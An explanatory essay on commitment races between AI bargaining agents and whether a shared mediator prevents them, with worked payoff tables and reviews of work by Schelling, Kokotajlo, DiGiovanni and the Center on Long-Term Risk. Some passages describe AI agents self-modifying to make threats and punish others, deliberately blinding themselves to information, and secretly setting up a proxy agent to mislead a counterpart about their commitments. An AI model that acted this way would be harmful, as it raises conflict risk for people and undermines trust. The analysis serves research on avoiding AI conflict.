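# Commitment races over whether and how to use a shared bargaining mediator

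## Commitment races and what a mediator is meant to do about them

In bargaining, a party makes a commitment when it gives up future options that it might later prefer. In a commitment race, each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have bound themselves to. Researchers who study bargaining between advanced AI systems worry about these races because software may be able to bind itself faster and more completely than people or governments can, and because parties that have committed to incompatible demands may be unable to avoid a fight. One possible remedy is a mediator, a third party or shared program that takes the parties' instructions and settles the outcome for those who agree to use it. One objection is that the parties will simply race to make commitments about the mediator instead. The strength of this objection depends on how the original race works and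 what a mediator changes in it.

### Commitment and credibility

The standard illustration is Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other and each chooses whether to swerve. Each driver most prefers to go straight while the other swerves, then for both to swerve, then to swerve alone, and least of all to crash. Suppose one driver visibly throws their steering wheel out of the window. Because that driver can no longer swerve, the other swerves to avoid a crash, so the first driver wins by giving up an option. This works only if the other driver sees it in time to swerve. If both drivers throw out their wheels at once, the cars collide.

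The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, worked out the same logic for ordinary deals. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Saying so achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would go higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept it. Schelling also saw that a commitment is weak if someone can undo it cheaply. Here, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet.

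A commitment influences the other party only if that party believes it will hold. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the usual ways to make commitments credible and their faults. Contracts don't cover every case and cost money to enforce, while reputation works only where others can monitor conduct and the parties are patient.

Schelling then imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. There, the first firm offer wins and ends the bargaining. If the parties bargain by letter, however, two binding offers can cross in the post, and then no sale takes place even though both parties wanted one. A party that cannot receive messages may also have the advantage, since news of the other's commitment cannot deter it from making its own.

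### Kokotajlo's argument

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, applied this reasoning to advanced AI. His argument concerns what he calls consequentialists, agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and give no weight to how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards because they will accept a poor deal to avoid a ruinous fight, even if the other party engineered that choice. He also calls them bullies because they will make a threat whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating. When two such agents meet, each will yield to a commitment the other has already made, so each wants to commit first.

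Commitment races do harm by pushing agents to commit too early. The agents would do better as a group if they learned about the world and each other before binding themselves, but each does better individually by binding itself a little earlier than the rest. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players do best by letting a pot grow, but each has reason to grab it one turn before the other would. Agents may therefore commit while they still know very little. Even a clever agent is not obviously safe, since it may have made its commitments before it became clever.

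In his example of how this goes wrong, two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are rules for picking one outcome from the set of possible agreements. The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. Both are respectable accounts of a fair deal, but they often pick different agreements. Years later the two systems meet, each makes a request it considers reasonable, and they end up locked into a war even though neither was greedy.

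*The Commitment Races problem* gives three reasons why threats and costly fights, though fairly rare among people today, might be more common among AI systems. An AI system could adopt a devastating commitment just by altering its code, it might establish credibility more easily, and some AI systems would be hard to retaliate against. Reputation restrains bullies when the stakes are low and the same parties meet often, but Kokotajlo doubts that it would work as well on AI systems. Players in a repeated game can sustain almost any division if each expects punishment for departing from it, so even then it is an advantage to go first and settle which departures will be punished. These are arguments rather than evidence, and Kokotajlo presented his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", though he later wrote that he considered the problem among the most important to think about.

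"First" here refers to logical time, the order in which agents work out facts about each other's reasoning. Kokotajlo treats clock time as only a helpful metaphor. Each agent learns about the other on its own timeline, and its choices depend on the commitments it has learned of by then. Suppose Alice settles her strategy on Monday and Bob settles his on Friday. Before settling hers, Alice studies Bob's code and concludes that he will make a high demand whatever she does, so she plans to give way. Alice acted earlier by the clock, but Bob went first in logical time, because her choice responds to his but not the reverse.

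Skill at predicting others can therefore be a handicap, much as being easy to reach by letter was in Schelling's story. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), describes an agent that deliberately cuts off its sources of information until it can make the commitment it wants, to show its counterpart that an early demand would not influence it. He adds that this is risky, because the counterpart might do the same. An updateless agent follows whatever policy looked best before it received its information. Kokotajlo sees similar pressure to become updateless, because doing so amounts to making a great many commitments at once.

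### Two agents and 100 units

A numerical example makes the incentives exact. The payoffs are invented for illustration and do not describe any actual dispute. Alice and Bob, two AI agents, both want 100 units of some resource, perhaps a block of computing capacity. Each can lock in a demand for 70 units or hold back. If neither commits, they split the resource evenly. If only one commits, the other takes the remaining 30. If both commit, they end up in a conflict that leaves each at −20, which is worse than walking away with nothing. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell:

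| | Bob holds back | Bob locks in 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice holds back** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Alice locks in 70** | 70, 30 | −20, −20 |

This is a game of Chicken played for units of a resource. If Alice can commit first and let Bob see it, Bob must choose between 30 and −20, so he takes 30. The first to commit gets 70 and the second gets 30, so each agent would give up much careful thought to avoid being second.

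A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither agent gains by changing only its own. If Alice and Bob each choose without knowing what the other has done, the game has two lopsided equilibria, one in which Alice commits and Bob holds back, and one in which Bob commits and Alice holds back. They avoid conflict if both expect the same one. But the game treats Alice and Bob identically, so the payoffs don't favour either of these equilibria over the other.

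There is also an equilibrium in which both agents randomise. Let *p* be the probability that Bob commits. Alice's expected payoffs are:

- from locking in 70: 70(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 70 − 90*p*
- from holding back: 50(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 50 − 20*p*

Alice will randomise only if the two are equal, which requires 70*p* = 20, or *p* = 2/7. By symmetry, Alice also commits with probability 2/7, about 29%. Each agent then expects 50 − 20 × 2/7, or about 44.3 units. Both commit with probability (2/7)² = 4/49, so conflict occurs in about 8.2% of cases.

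The whole shortfall from 50 comes from the 8.2% of cases that end in conflict, because in every other case the agents divide the full 100 units, fairly or not. Conflict reduces their combined payoff from 100 to −40, a loss of 140 units, and 4/49 of 140 is 11.4 units, or 5.7 for each agent. Conflict becomes rarer when its outcome is worse, since each agent has more to lose from it. If conflict left each agent at −150, each would commit only one time in ten, and conflict would occur in 1% of cases.

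The 44.3 is a benchmark, not a forecast, because it assumes that each agent is right about how often the other commits. DiGiovanni's model drops the assumption that AI bargainers will play a Nash equilibrium or hold well-calibrated beliefs about each other's commitments, and the example shows how much this assumption matters. If each agent believes the other will commit one time in five, locking in 70 appears to be worth 52 units and holding back only 46, so both commit every time and each gets −20.

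### What a mediator changes

If Alice and Bob each send a sealed instruction to a mediator that opens neither until it has both, Alice can no longer show Bob a finished demand and leave him to choose between 30 and −20. Neither instruction can respond to the other, and it doesn't matter which arrives first. Schelling made the related observation that negotiators may try to agree on secrecy when they both fear that public pledges would lead to a stalemate.

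Sealing the instructions makes both agents move at once instead of letting one move first, but the simultaneous game still has an 8.2% chance of conflict. The mediator therefore also needs a rule for demands that clash. For example, it could carry out compatible instructions as they stand but divide the resource evenly when both agents demand 70. This changes only one cell of the table, from −20 each to 50 each. Demanding 70 now earns an agent 50 instead of 30 if the other also demands 70, and 70 instead of 50 if the other holds back. So both demand 70, both receive 50, and no conflict occurs.

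The second feature matters because of logical time. A good predictor might know what is in a sealed envelope by working through the reasoning that produced the message. Under this rule, that knowledge is harmless. If Bob foresees that Alice will demand 70, his best reply is to demand 70 himself, and he still gets 50, so Alice gains nothing by being predictable and stubborn.

Replacing the conflict with an even split is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. Whether the mediator as a whole is a Pareto improvement depends on each agent's unmediated fallback, the payoff it expects without the mediator. In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, the fallback is 44.3 each, so both do better with the mediator's 50. If everyone instead expected the lopsided equilibrium in Alice's favour, her fallback would be 70, and a mediator that split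 evenly would leave her 20 units worse off.

A closely related notion is the disagreement point, the payoffs that the parties receive if they fail to agree. Bargaining solutions measure each side's gains from there. When two locked-in demands collide, the disagreement point is −20 each. When the parties are deciding whether to use a mediator, failing to agree only means bargaining without one, so the disagreement point is the unmediated fallback. Because the agents in the example are symmetric, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both choose 50 each from either disagreement point, but real disputes are rarely so symmetric. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, released *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* in April 2026. The agenda points out that such solutions require the agents to coordinate on a notion of a fair deal,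 and that even advanced AIs might fail to do so. A mediator must have some such rule built in.

### Advising and acting

The word "mediator" covers two rather different devices. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (2013), a study of a game about whether to go to a bar that may be crowded, distinguishes mediators that leave players to act for themselves from a more powerful type that acts on behalf of players who authorize it.

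A mediator can sometimes prevent conflict through advice alone. Suppose it tosses a fair coin and privately recommends that one agent demand 70 and the other hold back. The agent told to hold back knows that the other has been told to demand 70, and prefers 30 to −20. The agent told to demand 70 prefers 70 to 50. Both follow the advice, so they avoid conflict, and each expects 50 before the toss. But advice alone cannot get the agents to actually split 50-50. If the mediator recommends that both hold back, each agent could get 70 instead of 50 by ignoring the advice while the other follows it.

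Where the parties have private information, an adviser may do better still. Horner, Morelli and Squintani found that mediators, who can only make unenforceable recommendations, can be as effective as arbitrators in disputes where a party may be secretly weak or strong. The result depends on the mediator being able to collect information in confidence and avoid revealing to a strong party that its opponent is weak, which the parties cannot do by talking openly.

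The mediator in the running example is of the more powerful type because it divides the resource itself. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) defined such a mediator as a reliable entity that can ask agents for the right to play on their behalf and behaves in a way specified in advance. Agents can refuse and play the game directly. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) formalizes this. Each player *i* picks an ordinary action *s*ᵢ and a second number *d*ᵢ, which is 1 if the player delegates and 0 if not. The mediator is a function that takes all players' choices and returns the actions that are played, and it must leave player *i*'s action unchanged whenever *d*ᵢ = 0.

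*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) focuses on the simplest version, in which agents send the mediator no information beyond their agreement to join. A mediated equilibrium results when the mediator's strategy makes it an equilibrium for everyone to join, meaning that no agent gains by staying out if all the others join. This condition does not cover cases where an agent visibly commits to staying out before the others decide.

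The mediators in Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Routing Mediators* also differ in the information available to them, and a mediator that can observe what outsiders do has more ways to respond to them. Everything above assumes that the mediator is honest. *Conditional Recall* cites work on auctions showing that many standard mechanisms are infeasible without a further commitment device when a rational auctioneer can exploit what the bidders reveal. Alice and Bob therefore need a mediator that has credibly committed itself. The El Farol study describes earlier work on an algorithm that lets a group of players simulate a mediator among themselves, even if some of them are hostile, so the mediator need not be a third party.

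### Commitments with conditions

So far Alice and Bob could commit only to a flat demand for 70. Software agents may also be able to make subtler, conditional commitments, whose content depends on what the other party has committed to. A conditional commitment often takes the form of a program that reads the other party's program. Game theorists have studied this since 2004, when Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which agents commit to source code and inspect each other's code before they interact. In DiGiovanni's simplified example, Alice's program checks whether it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in to her demands. If it can, she demands everything; otherwise, she accepts no less than half and fights if they still disagree.

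This program takes all 100 units against a pushover. It settles for 50 against a program that insists on exactly half, whereas a flat demand for 70 would have ended at −20. It fights a Bob who has locked in 70. Conditions can therefore avoid some collisions but not all, and they work only as far as the agents can read each other. *Conditional Recall* notes that this is difficult when agents cannot fully inspect the code, or when its owner can change it after the inspection.

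Conditions can also be about the mediator. Alice might write a program that delegates only if Bob's does. She gives up little by doing this, and it encourages Bob to delegate too. But she could also write a program that delegates only to a mediator that guarantees her 60 units, and make sure Bob learns of it before he writes his own. That would start another commitment race, this time over which mediator to use.

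## The argument that the race moves up one level

Once Alice commits to using only a mediator that guarantees her 60 units, Bob can either accept a mediator that favours her or bargain without one. Each agent may therefore want to commit first.

The argument has five premises:

1. An agent can bind itself about mediators before the agents have agreed on any mediator.
2. The other agent learns of this commitment before it binds itself.
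3. The other agent then gives way.
4. The choice of mediator affects the split.
5. What an agent expects to gain from such a commitment exceeds what it expects to lose from a clash.

If all five premises are true, the agents are in a commitment race over mediators. Premise 5 matters because Bob may be trying the same thing at the same time.

No published work appears to state this argument about mediators explicitly. The five premises are reconstructed from writing on commitment races and on bargaining between AI systems, and most of that writing is about procedures other than mediators.

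### Earlier versions of the argument

The closest thing to a source for this argument is a comment exchange under Kokotajlo's 2019 post. A reader proposed that an agent could commit early to a joint procedure instead of a demand. When the agent later met a bargaining partner, the two would use some protocol to agree on a model of the world, then apply a rule such as the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to that model. The agent could keep learning after committing, because the terms would depend on what both parties believed when they met. The reader admitted that the agents would still have to settle which rules and protocols they would accept.

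Kokotajlo asked whether the race would still exist under this proposal, but over which other commitments to make and when. He was checking his understanding, and thought the commitment might well be reasonable, but he wondered what to do about otherwise cooperative agents that, for some reason, don't want to agree on a world-model with their counterpart. Such an agent refuses a shared procedure, though not necessarily for gain. The reader suggested an escape clause, under which an agent follows the protocol unless its counterpart offers reasons that convince a trusted "deliberation module", but did not know how to build one. Kokotajlo liked the idea, provided that the module was neither a coward nor a bully.

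A second online discussion, about how several idealised agents might merge into one, comes closer to the argument about mediators. One participant proposed that the agents honour the commitments they would have made behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew who they were or what they valued. To work out what those commitments are, the agents need a shared prior, meaning the beliefs they hold before they have any evidence. A critic imagined five priors that all seemed natural but led to slightly different outcomes, and asked why a race would not recur over which one to use. An agent that did best under the third prior might commit very early to using only that one, if it expected the other agents to give in.

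If we replace priors with mediators, this becomes selective acceptance. The critic claimed only that commitment races have no general theoretical solution, so any reassurance has to come from details about the actual agents. The critic did not claim that such a race was inevitable. The same is true of mediators, and the premises need to be examined separately because each depends on different details.

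### Refusal and selective acceptance

A meta-level commitment is a binding commitment about which mediator or procedure to accept, rather than about the split itself. Alice could commit to using no mediator (a refusal commitment) or to using only mediators that guarantee her at least a stated share, such as the 60 units above (selective acceptance).

Refusal and selective acceptance put pressure on Bob in different ways. A refusal requires nothing of him and returns both agents to unmediated bargaining. It helps Alice only if she expects to get more there than the mediator would give her, perhaps because she is quicker at locking in demands. Selective acceptance still lets Bob reach an agreement with her, but on her terms.

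Commitments about mediators also clash differently from commitments to demands. If both agents refuse to use a mediator, their commitments are compatible. If each will accept only a mediator that guarantees it 60 units, no mediator can satisfy both, because there are only 100 units to divide. In both cases the agents bargain without a mediator. They may still end up fighting, but the clash over mediators does not itself put them at −20, as a clash between two demands for 70 would. This makes premise 5 easier to satisfy than the equivalent claim about demands.

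Premise 4 is easy to support with examples. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) describes two stakeholders, people or companies that deploy AI agents, who must each choose a communication format for their agents' negotiations. If both choose free-form language, the first stakeholder gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose a structured format, these payoffs are reversed. If they choose different formats, each gets −2. One possible mediator promises payments that make free-form language the better choice for each stakeholder whatever the other does. Another tosses a fair coin and recommends the same format to both. Both mediators prevent the mismatch, but the first gives the stakeholders 5 and 3, while the second gives each an expected payoff of 4. The first stakeholder would therefore like to insist on the mediator that promises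 payments, while the second would like to insist on the one that tosses a coin.

A party may have reason to refuse a mediator even if it increases the total payoff. In another of their examples, two stakeholders choose agents to bargain over a contract and end up with 3.90 each. If a platform bans a market-price tool that gives the second stakeholder more bargaining power, the first gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second stakeholder loses 0.05.

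An agent may place conditions on a procedure for reasons other than getting a larger share. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. Because these changes make conflict less harmful, an agent might exploit them by demanding more. Its counterpart may therefore agree to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. Alice could reasonably commit to using a mediator only on the same condition.

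As for premise 3, Kokotajlo's consequentialists would usually give way, but other agents need not. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a board game in which a friend announced that he was committed to making Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo made a certain move, and Kokotajlo did not comply.

### Binding oneself before a mediator exists

Premise 1 requires Alice to make a commitment about mediators when she may not yet know what she will demand or which mediators anyone will propose. DiGiovanni's model of June 2026 shows how this could work. It divides bargaining into two phases, before and after a time *T*, when both agents first know the single program that each has committed to. After *T*, the programs bargain by reporting to each other their demands and what each agent will do if bargaining fails, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. Bargaining ends when the agents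 agree on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones.

Most of the strategically interesting choices come before *T*. At any time before then, an agent can credibly commit to constraints on the program it will use, open or close channels for learning about the other agent's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. It may make some partial or "meta" commitments early and delay choosing a single program until it has learned more or can make more advanced commitments.

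The model contains no mediator, but its constraints can easily cover one. A refusal commitment rules out every program that delegates to a mediator. Selective acceptance at 60 rules out every program that delegates to a mediator guaranteeing Alice less than 60. Both commitments leave everything else open, including what she will demand if the agents bargain directly.

Partial commitments also let an agent give up less by committing early, because it can settle one point about mediators and leave the rest for later. The sealed instructions described earlier don't prevent early commitment, because they hide only what the agents tell the mediator. Alice can still announce her terms for using the mediator before she sends it anything.

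A stakeholder could commit even earlier, when designing the agent. Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of model, prompts, tools and training as a separate game that stakeholders play before their agents meet. A stakeholder could deploy an agent that cannot delegate to an outside program, or train one to reject any mediator that offers less than 60 units. The commitment would then exist before anyone proposed a mediator to the deployed agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue for mediating this design stage. That would bring the mediator in sooner, but stakeholders might then make commitments about that mediator too.

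Designers could also make a refusal commitment by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that AI systems, or the people who oversee them, might mistakenly lock out the option of using safe Pareto improvements. One type of safe Pareto improvement requires an agent to adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal that others can threaten in place of what the agent originally cared about. In one of the Center's examples, developers strictly prohibit an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war had wiped out humanity, nobody could approve the AI's adoption of a surrogate goal. A security rule against handing decisions to outside systems could similarly block the use of a mediator, even if nobody meant to gain a bargaining advantage from it.

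The same abilities could support commitments to accept mediation. DiGiovanni's examples of partial commitments include putting strong norms of impartiality or symmetry into an auditable model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave. A developer who did this could bind Alice to accept an even-handed mediator before she had a chance to refuse one. Premise 1 is only that early commitments are possible, which leaves open which ones agents will make.

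An agent may also be unable to commit this early with much precision. DiGiovanni's model assumes that the commitments agents make are fully credible, but it leaves open which commitments they can make, including whether they can commit to complex behaviour in situations that may never arise. The model therefore shows that premise 1 is coherent, but not that any particular AI system could act on it. An AI that binds itself by altering its own code may be able to alter it again. Kokotajlo recalls resolving to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and later being glad that he hadn't been able to commit to anything.

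Alice must also decide what counts as a mediator before she has seen the candidates. If she refuses only third parties, Bob can propose a program that the two of them run jointly. If she refuses to let anything act on her behalf, Bob can suggest a coin toss that only recommends what each should do. A broader refusal would close these gaps, but it might also forbid services she needs, such as a trusted server that lets her prove her commitments to Bob. A commitment to selective acceptance is even harder to write, because Alice needs a test for whether an unfamiliar mediator guarantees her 60 units. An agent could plausibly make a crude commitment of either kind, but a crude commitment is more likely than a careful one to exclude a mediator that would have suited the agent.

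### Whether the other agent finds out in time

Under premise 2, Alice's commitment must reach Bob, and he must believe it, before he binds himself. Any delay makes this less likely. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs can each lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may therefore lock in the demand before either sees that the other has. The example is about demands, but Alice and Bob could both lock in "60 for me or no mediator" in the same way.

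The chance that both agents commit before either can react depends on how long verification takes relative to the period in which they might commit. Suppose Alice and Bob each plan to commit at a random moment within a ten-hour period, and each needs one hour to verify the other's commitment. If their chosen moments are less than an hour apart, neither can react in time. For a verification delay *d* and a period of length *L*, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − *d*/*L*)², which here is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If the fear of being second leads both to commit within the first two hours, the probability rises to 1 − 0.5², or 75%. If both commit within the first hour, it is 100%.

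So premise 2 becomes less likely to hold as the agents hurry, and according to the argument they will hurry. This helps the designer of a mediator only a little, because Alice and Bob could still each hope to be first and bind themselves to incompatible conditions, and then neither gets to use the mediator. The delay does lower the expected gain from trying to be first, so an agent that understands it has a reason to hold back.

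Conditional commitments are one possible solution. Alice could insist on 60 units but drop this condition if she verifies that Bob has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this is enough in the case of demands. Each AI may expect that showing it will back down from a clash would lead the other to demand more, and so may prefer an unconditional commitment. The same reasoning applies to conditions on a mediator, and it would leave both agents inflexible.

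Bob also has to believe what he sees. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* explains why this may be harder than early discussions of AI safety assumed, since they often imagined elegant systems that could read each other's source code. Systems produced by large-scale training may be opaque to one another, much as human brains are, and may differ from one another far more than people do. Greater intelligence does not necessarily solve the problem. The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet after years of effort researchers still could not explain most of how they work together. Even if an AI rebuilt itself so that others could inspect it, they would struggle to rule out that it had secretly changed its environment first. For example, Alice might set up another agent that can delegate for her, then show Bob that her own code cannot delegate. If Bob suspects this,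 he may keep proposing the even-handed mediator and wait for her to accept it.

The same article notes that a commitment can be easier to believe if a simple automatic mechanism carries it out, separately from the rest of the agent's reasoning. This favours refusing every mediator over accepting only some. Alice might put her claim to the resource behind a lock that no outside program can operate, and Bob would need to understand only the lock. If her mechanism accepted some mediators, it would have to assess each one, so Bob would have more to check and more reason to suspect a loophole.

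If the agents cannot read each other directly, several of them could jointly build a much more capable system to verify their commitments. This arbitrator would only check whether agents meant what they said, and would not divide the resource or punish anyone. Because the agents had built it together, each could be fairly confident that none of the others had secretly biased it. Running it would take a lot of resources, so the commitments it made possible would have to be worth more than those resources.

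Alice may need one trusted third party, the arbitrator, to convince Bob that she will not use another, the mediator. She isn't contradicting herself, because the two have different roles. But whoever sets the arbitrator's rules could bar it from verifying any refusal of mediation, which would stop Alice if she had no other way to convince Bob. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* also describes networks in which two agents that cannot read each other rely on a third that both can trust, perhaps because it shares software with one and a history with the other. Alice could use a chain like this to get around the arbitrator.

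DiGiovanni sets these problems aside by assuming that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. He accepts that neither assumption will hold in real bargaining, but doesn't generally expect this to change which interventions against AI conflict are most promising. Premise 2 depends on these assumptions more than his conclusion does, because Alice gains no advantage from going first if Bob doesn't believe her announcement.

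### Refusing to look

Bob may also avoid learning of Alice's commitments by closing the channel that would reveal them. In DiGiovanni's model, this channel could be a server that both agents trust to report what each has committed to.

Suppose Bob wants to write a program that delegates to the even-handed mediator whenever Alice's program does, but he needs another day to make this commitment verifiable. If he keeps checking the server, Alice can use that day to post her condition of 60 units, expecting him to read it and adjust. If he closes the channel and she can see that it is closed, she knows he will finish his program without reading anything she posts. She then has less reason to post her condition, because it can no longer push him into giving way but can still keep her out of the even-handed mediator.

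Closing the channel works only if Alice learns of it before she commits. Bob's refusal to look is also a commitment, and it is subject to the same delay as hers. If she posts her condition at nine and learns at ten that he stopped reading at half past eight, both have bound themselves without influencing the other. An agent may therefore hurry to close its channel for the same reason that others hurry to make demands.

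If both agents close their channels, each spends the day writing a program without knowing what the other is writing. Bob's program might accept only an even split, while Alice's accepts only 60 units or more. Either agent might have changed its plan if it had seen the other's in time, but each closed its channel to avoid being the one to change. They learn of the conflict only when both programs are final.

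Alice might also be able to force Bob to verify her commitments, a possibility that DiGiovanni's model leaves open. If she can, his closed channel does not protect him. If she cannot, she could still write a program that treats him worse when he has locked in his own program without checking hers. Bob would then have to weigh the penalty against the bargaining advantage of ignorance, but only if he learns about the penalty.

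A closed channel blocks messages, but it doesn't stop Bob from working out what Alice has probably done. Since "first" refers to logical time, Alice can influence him without sending anything if he reasons carefully enough about her. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence, originally proposed that an agent could resist this influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other agent. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and withdrew the claim that resistance was easy. The author still hoped, but only that if both sides raced and their commitments overlapped a little, the proposal could keep the overlap from escalating into disaster.

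Even if the original proposal had worked, it would have required more of Bob than closing a channel does. He would have had to avoid thinking about Alice in too much detail and convince her that he had avoided it. A server can show her that he has read no messages since half past eight, but not what he has worked out on his own.

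## What refusing a mediator, or accepting only a favourable one, can win

Even if Alice commits first, and Bob learns of her commitment in time and believes it, how much she can win depends on what each agent would get by bargaining without a mediator. In the running example, each would get 44.3 units without a mediator, compared with 50 with an even-handed one.

### The limit set by the fallback

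A plain refusal therefore costs Alice 5.7 units, and going first does nothing to change that, because Bob has nothing to give way on.

Refusing an even-handed mediator benefits Alice only if she expects more than 50 units without one. Suppose she is the better direct bargainer and expects 55 units without a mediator, while Bob expects 35. She declines the even-handed mediator because it would give her only 50. She has no reason to hurry, because declining is worth the same to her before or after Bob commits. Direct bargaining wastes 10 of the 100 units, so both agents would do better with a mediator that gave Alice between 55 and 65 and Bob the rest.

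An agent decides whether to accept a mediator based on what it expects to get without one, and that expectation may be wrong. The miscalibrated agents from the original race each expect 52 units from direct bargaining, so each turns down the even-handed mediator, and both finish at −20. Their expectations add up to 104 units, but the resource is only 100, so no mediator could offer both agents what they expect. By refusing, each ends up 70 units worse off, although neither was trying to commit to refusal before the other.

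Alice can gain from selective acceptance even when her fallback is below 50 units. Bob accepts her condition only if it leaves him at least the 44.3 units he expects from direct bargaining, so she can get at most 100 − 44.3, or 55.7 units. The condition of 60 units discussed so far is too high for this example because it would leave Bob with 40. He would do better without a mediator, and both agents would get 44.3.

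More generally, the agent that commits first can take no more than the whole resource minus the other's fallback. Here the two fallbacks add up to 88.6, so agents in a race over mediators compete only for the remaining 11.4 units. Direct bargaining loses this amount to conflict on average, and mediation saves it. An agent that commits second instead of first gets at most 11.4 units less, whereas in the race to lock in 70 it gets 40 less.

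The same limit appears in ordinary bargaining, where one party makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. In Miettinen and Perea's *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (2010), both parties can first commit, at a small cost, to rejecting anything below a chosen share. With a single round of bargaining, the responder commits to a share that leaves the proposer only what it would get if the talks failed, and the proposer offers that share. If the parties were dividing 100 units and failure were worth 44.3 to the proposer, the responder would get 55.7.

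Alice can get past the limit by also committing to what she will do without a mediator. Suppose she commits to using a mediator only if it gives her 70 units, and to locking in a demand for 70 otherwise. Bob's fallback drops from 44.3 to 30, so he accepts a mediator that gives him 30. But he accepts because of the locked-in demand, which would have won Alice 70 units even without a mediator. If Bob makes the same commitment, no mediator can satisfy both agents, so both lock in their demands and get −20 each. This is the original commitment race, and a mediator can't prevent it merely by being available, though one that penalises refusers might.

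### When both agents insist

Now let the agents choose at the same time, each without knowing what the other has done. Each can insist on a mediator that guarantees it 55 units, or stay flexible. A flexible agent accepts the other's preferred mediator if the other insists, and an even-handed one otherwise. If both insist, they bargain directly. Alice's payoff comes first:

| | Bob stays flexible | Bob insists on 55 |
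|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 45, 55 |
| **Alice insists on 55** | 55, 45 | 44.3, 44.3 |

This is another game of Chicken, but with a much milder crash. As before, it has an equilibrium in which both agents randomise. Let *q* be the probability that Bob insists. Alice's expected payoffs are:

- from insisting: 55(1 − *q*) + 44.3*q*
- from staying flexible: 50(1 − *q*) + 45*q*

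With the unrounded fallback of 310/7, these are equal when *q* = 7/8. Both agents insist with probability (7/8)², so mediation fails in 76.6% of cases. Direct bargaining then leads to conflict in 4 cases out of 49, so the overall conflict rate is 49/64 × 4/49 = 1/16, or 6.25%. The rate is 8.2% without a mediator and zero with a mediator that neither agent contests. Each agent expects 45.6 units, so the contested mediator adds less than a quarter of the 5.7 units that an uncontested one would.

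Mediation fails so often because failure does so little harm. By insisting, Alice gains 5 units if Bob is flexible. If he insists too, she gets 44.3 instead of the 45 she would otherwise have accepted, a loss of only 0.7. Insisting is therefore worthwhile unless the chance of a clash exceeds 5/(5 + 0.7), or 7/8 using the unrounded loss. When the agents race to lock in demands for 70, the possible gain is 20 units and the possible loss is 50, so locking in is worthwhile only if the chance of a clash is below 20/(20 + 50), or 2/7. As a result, the agents risk a clash over mediators about three times as often as a clash over demands.

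When a clash does less damage, Alice's commitment is also less persuasive. Suppose Bob sees that she has insisted on 55 but suspects that she might relent. If he is considering the same condition for himself, he should give way only if he thinks hers is at least 87.5% likely to hold. A locked-in demand for 70 deters him from locking in his own even if he thinks it is only 28.6% likely to hold, because he would lose much more in a clash. Premise 3, that the other agent gives way, therefore requires a much more credible commitment in the race over mediators than in a race to lock in demands.

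The results are sensitive to how much the agents insist on. If the condition were 52 units instead of 55, each agent would insist with probability 35%, mediation would fail in 12.3% of cases, and conflict would occur in 1%. An agent gains less by imposing a smaller condition, and the other agent has more to lose from a clash. In general, the probability that an agent insists equals the extra share it asks for above 50, divided by the gap between 50 and the fallback.

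The fallback matters just as much. The next table keeps the condition at 55 units and the conflict payoff at −20, but supposes that direct bargaining leads to conflict more often, perhaps because the agents read each other badly:

| Fallback for each agent | Conflict with no mediator | Most that one agent can extract | Chance that each insists on 55 | Mediation fails | Conflict with contested mediator |
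|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44.3 | 8.2% | 55.7 | 87.5% | 76.6% | 6.25% |
| 40 | 14.3% | 60 | 50% | 25% | 3.6% |
| 30 | 28.6% | 70 | 25% | 6.25% | 1.8% |

A worse fallback makes agents more careful not to lose the mediator, so the mediator prevents more conflict. But a worse fallback also lets an agent that goes first extract more, which may tempt both agents to demand more. Suppose the fallback is 30 and each agent considers insisting on 67.5 units instead of 55. Each then insists with probability 7/8, mediation again fails in 76.6% of cases, and conflict occurs in 21.9%. The benefit of a worse fallback therefore disappears if the agents' demands grow with the amount they can extract.

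A more destructive conflict can have the opposite effect. If a fight left each agent at −150, as in the earlier variation, the agents would fight so rarely that their fallback would rise to 48. Alice could then extract at most 52, so insisting on 55 would fail.

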